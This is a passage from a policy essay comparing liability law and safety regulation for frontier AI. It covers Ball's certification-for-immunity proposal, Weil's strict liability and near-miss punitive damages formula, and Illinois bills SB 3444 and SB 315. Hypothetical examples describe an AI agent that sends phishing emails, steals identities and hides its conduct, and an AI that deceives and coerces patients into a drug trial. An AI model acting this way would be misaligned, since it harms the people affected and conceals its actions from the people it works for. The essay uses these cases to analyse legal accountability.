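The European version of this position is that governments should apply existing rules before adding more. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that when national governments discussed the AI Liability Directive in 2024, France said it might "do more harm than good" and Czechia noted that no court cases showed a need for it. But a heavy burden of proof also keeps cases rare, so their absence doesn't show that the directive was unnecessary. The governments' replies on product liability in 1999 had the same weakness.

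Rules also go out of date quickly in this field. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly among the most capable. Ball doubts that a central regulator would keep up. The American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips lacked money and modern computers despite support from both parties. A regulator would also attract lobbying from professions that AI threatens, including lawyers and doctors, who could ask it to slow the technology down to protect their own interests.

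Defenders of rules can partly answer the concern that rules become outdated. The laws in California and New York place their main duties on companies above a certain revenue, so a large developer cannot escape them by adopting a new training method. The laws also require developers to write their own safety frameworks, so officials do not need to know the right precautions in advance. But each company then largely sets its own standard.

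Europe's rules have a different weakness. In April 2025 Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, who had worked on the liability directive and the AI Act in the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission about its withdrawal of the directive. According to Nannini, they recalled that negotiators had taken key safeguards out of the Act on the promise that the directive would cover them. If they are right, the Act is the kind of rule that is too weak without lawsuits behind it in Shavell's model. Legislators who want rules to come first should write them to work even if liability law never follows.

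### Lawsuits before rules

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, calls liability "indispensable" and wants it to be the backbone of AI governance. Weil argues that a legislature has to agree roughly how large the danger is before it can decide how much precaution to require, and expert opinion ranges from negligible to catastrophic. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because developers pay for the harm their systems cause. It also makes use of what developers know and gives them a continuing reason to look for new dangers after the product is on sale.

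A developer that underestimates how dangerous its AI is will also underestimate the damages it will owe, so liability may do little to deter the most overconfident company until it has lost a case.

Weil doesn't think ordinary negligence law is enough, and gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability would make the company weigh that second question itself, since it would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

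Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that applies this idea narrowly. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to send phishing emails, steal identities and hide what it has done. The user meant no harm and could not have noticed. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution the developer skipped that would have stopped the agent, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the victims showed that the conduct would have been a legal wrong had a human done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

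Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks American courts already have a suitable doctrine. Some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, stay dangerous however careful everyone is, and whoever carries them out is strictly liable. Porcaro argues that advanced models qualify because their developers say that the models are getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. Under strict liability, a jury would not have to interpret current research to decide what counted as reasonable care. Porcaro admits that courts have built this doctrine around injuries and property damage, so they would have to stretch it to cover stolen data.

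American officials Scott Bessent and David Sacks prefer lawsuits to new rules, but they want something different from Weil and Porcaro. They rely on existing law, which for most AI harms still requires proof of carelessness, a standard Weil considers too weak.

Ball makes the fullest case against putting liability first, arguing that judges and jurors with no expertise in AI development would set its first real standards, in whichever case happened to arrive first. By most estimates, only about half of the money paid out in American injury cases reaches the victims. Lawyers also go after the richest defendant, who may not be the most responsible. A Chinese start-up sold an agent called Manus that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball expects that anyone it harmed would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue. Lyons (2025) adds in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*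 that special liability rules for AI would deter people from using it and favour large firms over start-ups.

As Weil argues, strict liability would solve part of this problem because juries would not set a standard of care. It would also give a company the same basic incentive in every state. Juries would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which is the hardest question in the chatbot suicide cases.

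Delay is a bigger problem for the liability-first position. Mass litigation over American medical devices typically lasted about seven years, and a developer may replace a model several times over those years. Until the first judgments, developers would have no safety rules to follow and would not know what damages they would owe for carelessness. People would have to get hurt before anyone learned what the law required, as happened with the Dalkon Shield.

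### Protection in return for certification

Ball proposes that a government commission license private organisations to write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these organisations, which would audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The idea of competing private regulators comes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) still recommends it, alongside registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents.

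Ball defends the protection by arguing that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If somebody uses a phone to defraud a thousand people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball also imagines a world of apes in which one person finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. If the spring's owner were liable for everything people did after drinking from it, nobody would sell the water.

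A developer would lose the protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, and the protection would not cover what the developer's own systems do. OpenAI would therefore have remained liable for the breach of Hugging Face. To stop developers from choosing the laxest private regulator, the commission could cancel a lax regulator's licence, which would immediately end protection for every developer that regulator had certified.

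Whether certification improves safety depends on the standard and on which companies join. In the earlier worked example, the invented maker with a dangerous product and enough money to pay damages chose care level C, which cost 0.45 million euros, and expected to pay victims another 0.2 million. It would accept any certificate that cost less than 0.65 million in total. A strict certifier could therefore make it more careful than lawsuits did, but a lax one that asked only for level B would make it less careful. With assets of 5 million, the same maker expected to pay only 0.17 million in damages, so it would not spend even 0.2 million on a certificate, which means the protection is worth least to the companies that safety rules control best.

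Ball's scheme would also make it harder for people harmed by misuse to sue developers. To argue that developers should be made to prevent misuse, Ball describes an AI agent that helps criminals commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If a certified developer failed to prevent those frauds, the victims could sue only the criminals, unless they could show gross negligence by the developer. Ball offers softer versions for legislators who find full protection too generous. One would protect developers only in incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Another would replace immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

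Illinois considered a version that was harder to defend. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have kept this protection without passing an audit, as long as they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

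Ball's softer version withdraws protection as the harm gets larger, while SB 3444 did the reverse. A careless developer could have been liable if its model seriously injured 99 people, but not if it seriously injured 100. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) also shows that a developer could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. It could have used that agreement to block a lawsuit in Illinois, even though following the rules does not protect it from lawsuits by injured people in Europe.

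OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that proving intent in a case about AI would be very hard. OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative wrote to the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and said that some people had mistaken the company's earlier silence on that clause for approval, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The bill went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the last step that BillTrack50 (2026) lists. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315 instead, which requires safety frameworks and yearly audits but includes no liability shield. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

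### Both at once

One argument for starting rules and liability together is that each depends on the other. Hacker argued in 2023 that the AI Act gave people harmed by AI no rights of their own, while the EU's liability proposals contained no substantive rules on how to build AI, so a court applying one would constantly need the other. Nannini adds that without a common European liability law for discrimination or invasion of privacy, a start-up that sells across the EU has to bear the cost of understanding 27 national systems, which is easier for an American company with a large legal department.

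Several recent proposals would increase developers' liability. The Illinois bill SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would have required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The CLAIM Act would add strict liability at the federal level, where Amodei and others want mandatory testing. Sam Altman has reportedly suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks, which could either increase developers' liability or, like Ball's proposal, limit it.

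Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for "shared residual liability", in which each frontier company bears part of the catastrophic losses its competitors cause. Every company would then gain from sharing its safety research, because a competitor's accident would cost it money too. Weil says liability alone cannot solve this public-good problem. The nuclear industry's accident pool works in a similar way, though with far more members. A Lawfare article presents the same idea as a remedy for slow regulators, because companies would find the precautions themselves.

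Others would require insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California that insurance probably will not work without liability. Their warning is consistent with the experience of insurers who had no claims to learn from.

Adopting safety rules and liability together would cost developers more than either alone, and some developers would bear more of that cost than others. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself. Ball argues that courts could nearly always find that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, should have done more, because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards. Combining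 rules and liability is the best-supported option for harms that a company can pay for, since rules can control poor firms while liability controls rich ones. But its advocates need to explain what they would do about open models, and few of them do.

### A catastrophe no company could pay for

Liability stops working in the worst case. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could leave the developer unable to pay the damages. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* also raises this second problem, which strict liability does not solve.

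Weil's solution is to make the company pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that shows the same weakness. Weil's essay *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough willing patients, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. They sue, and the court makes the company pay for their injuries. It also adds punitive damages, beyond the victims' loss, to cover the disaster that the same system might have caused.

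A formula sets each victim's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of the disaster, its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is the expected total of all ordinary losses the system causes. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of the disaster, and 0.2 if they cut the disaster risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of that measure over all ordinary harms.

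Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. N is then $100 million. The system also does $20 million of ordinary harm to patients it deceived and customers it gave wrong answers.

| | Deceived patients | Customers given wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $4 million | $16 million |
| Link to the disaster (EP) | 1 | 0.25 |
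| Punitive damages for a victim who lost $2 million | $25 million | $6.25 million |
| Total punitive damages | $50 million | $50 million |

The average link, weighted by the size of the losses, is 0.4. A patient who lost $2 million suffered a tenth of the ordinary harm and has a link to the disaster 2.5 times the average, so the award is a quarter of N. The awards total $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the disaster.

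Suppose a better training method costs $30 million and would halve both the deception and the disaster risk. Without punitive damages, the developer would save only $2 million, half of what it owes the patients, so it would not use the method. Punitive damages would add $50 million to the savings, enough for the developer to use it.

The formula also guards against one kind of cheating. If the developer stopped the deception without reducing the disaster risk, the customers' share would grow and the total would still be $100 million. The developer would escape only if no ordinary harm remained. In a discussion below Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might have strong incentives to eliminate the warning signs while doing little about the catastrophe. The formula therefore has to give heavy weight to the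 link between the warning signs and the catastrophe.

Weil concedes that the proposal would work badly if near misses were rare, or if executives expected them to be. Suppose a system has only a 10 percent chance of causing any ordinary harm. To make the developer expect to pay $100 million, a court would have to award $1 billion when a case arises. If the chance is one in a thousand, the award would have to be $100 billion, about twice OpenAI's annualised revenue. The developer could not pay that, so its assets would again limit the deterrence.

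The same thing happens if the disaster is bad enough. Weil says that a company whose system carries a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction should pay one millionth of the value of the harm extinction would cause. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, about the figure American regulators use, that comes to $80 billion. If the risk were one in 10,000, it would be $8 trillion. So the proposal extends liability to larger disasters than ordinary damages can cover, but not to the very largest.

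Judges would face several legal obstacles to awarding punitive damages for near misses. American law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on a disaster that did not happen. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a 2024 paper on the government as insurer of last resort, warns that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be lawful, and the patient's award in the example is 12.5 times the loss. The ratio could be far higher in real near misses. Porcaro notes that the data known to have been stolen in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face were answers to a hacking test, so ordinary damages might be tiny. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute would still be subject to the constitutional limits.

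Jurors would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that specialist testers list the ways a system could cause a disaster and estimate whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. A jury would base its estimate on what a reasonable developer should have known at the time. Weil accepts that there may be no single right answer, only a range. If one jury settled on 1 in 100,000 and another on one in a million, the bill for the same system would differ by a factor of ten. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* calls the result a noisy signal and suggests that near misses closely related to the disaster may be hard to find.

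That paper would have the government insure the disaster instead and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Someone would still have to estimate N, but an official could do so before release, with access to the developer's test results, and revise the estimate every year. The developer would learn which changes lower its premium before anyone got hurt. In the summary, Weil suggests a related law that would require more insurance as a system's dangerous capabilities grow, for training as well as for release. A company could then train a more dangerous system only if an insurer agreed to cover it.

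Both ideas resemble safety rules more than lawsuits because they take effect before any harm. For disasters of this size, safety rules should come first, because testing before release and the power to stop dangerous training are effective regardless of how much the developer can pay in damages. Punitive damages for near misses could still help, particularly against a rich developer that treats warning signs as routine.

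### Start dates and products already on sale

Some gap between safety rules and liability is likely, whichever comes first. Legislators can soften it by fixing a start date for liability. European manufacturers had no such date after the Commission's 1976 proposal. A statute can announce liability before the first injury, whereas courts, as Weil points out, can only decide cases as they arrive.

A date helps only if companies believe it will be kept. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, and most member states missed the 1988 deadline for product liability. One remedy is to put liability into an EU regulation instead of a directive, because a regulation takes effect without national laws. Another is to write the start of liability into the same law as the safety rules, so that victims still have some protection if the rules are postponed.

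The comparison with older products overstates the damage from a missed date in one respect. A kettle maker that chooses a cheap design during the gap may sell it for twelve years, but AI developers replace their models much sooner and can adapt the next one to the new law. The comparison fits better for decisions that carry over from one model to the next, such as what data to collect or whether to build detailed logging.

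The gap lasts longest for products already on sale. The 1985 and 2024 directives both exclude them, understandably, because a manufacturer cannot redesign a heater that is already in someone's bedroom and did not price it with liability in mind. That reason is much weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change, restrict or switch it off at any time. A legislature could therefore give a year's notice and then apply liability to all harm that such a model causes after the start date, whenever the developer first released it.

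Nearly thirty years after Congress exempted older medical devices from full approval, the FDA was still clearing far more new devices for resembling the exempt ones than it fully approved. If an AI law exempted existing models, developers would similarly have a reason to present each new model as an update of an old one. For open-weight models, however, a cut-off based on the release date is fairer, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

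### Evidence, shields and temporary funds

A duty to keep evidence is probably the cheapest way to reduce the harm from a gap between safety rules and liability, because evidence lost during the gap can't be recovered once liability arrives. PIP's purchasing records helped French women win against TÜV many years later. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on managing risks in frontier AI, draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation also protects responsible developers by reducing their exposure to claims.

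Incident reports work less well if the deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. According to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the breach of Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. A reporting duty needs to come with a duty to monitor, because a company that does not look for incidents may not discover them. A register of AI agents, which Hadfield recommends, might let victims find out whose agent attacked them.

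AI evidence is also harder to preserve than a faulty pacemaker, which a hospital can store. A model's answer can depend on its version, its instructions, the tools it used and chance, so an expert may need the exact model and the log of the incident. Those logs contain private conversations, and European data protection law limits how long companies may keep them. A sensible compromise would be for companies to keep full logs only for reported incidents and a short period before them. The regulator would publish the incident reports with personal details removed, because victims' lawyers could not use the reports that the FDA kept hidden.

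If legislators shield developers from liability, they should set an end date for the shield so that it lapses unless they renew it. The 1976 clause behind the *Riegel* ruling had no such date, so Congress never had to reconsider it. SB 3444 would have ended if federal rules overlapped with it, but it had no fixed end date. An end date does not guarantee real scrutiny, though. Congress passed the nuclear industry's liability cap in 1957 for ten years and has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

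The device evidence is mixed on when the review should take place. Rogers's estimates suggest that lawsuits are a poor substitute for review when a technology is young, which is a reason to keep strict checks on AI but not to give up lawsuits. A shield also becomes outdated faster in AI, because a certificate may describe safeguards that nobody still considers adequate. Two or three years seems a reasonable limit, after which the shield should not cover new harm, even from models released while it was in force.

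An interim compensation fund would help people injured during the gap. The best American model is the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created after lawsuits made it hard for companies to keep making vaccines. According to Ball, an estimated 85 percent of its money reaches victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury cases. The program combined protection for manufacturers with payment for victims, but Ball's proposal includes only the protection for manufacturers. A similar fund would have helped the women with PIP implants who were still waiting for a medical assessment thirteen years after the discovery.

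The vaccine programme works partly because doctors can list the injuries each vaccine is known to cause. AI has no such list, so a fund for all AI harm would spend much of its money deciding who qualified. The fund could begin with a narrow group whose losses are easy to verify, such as people whose files an AI agent deleted. A flat levy on developers would give none of them a reason to be careful, so the fund should instead be able to recover what it has paid from the developer responsible once liability begins. This would also give insurers a record of claims from the gap years.
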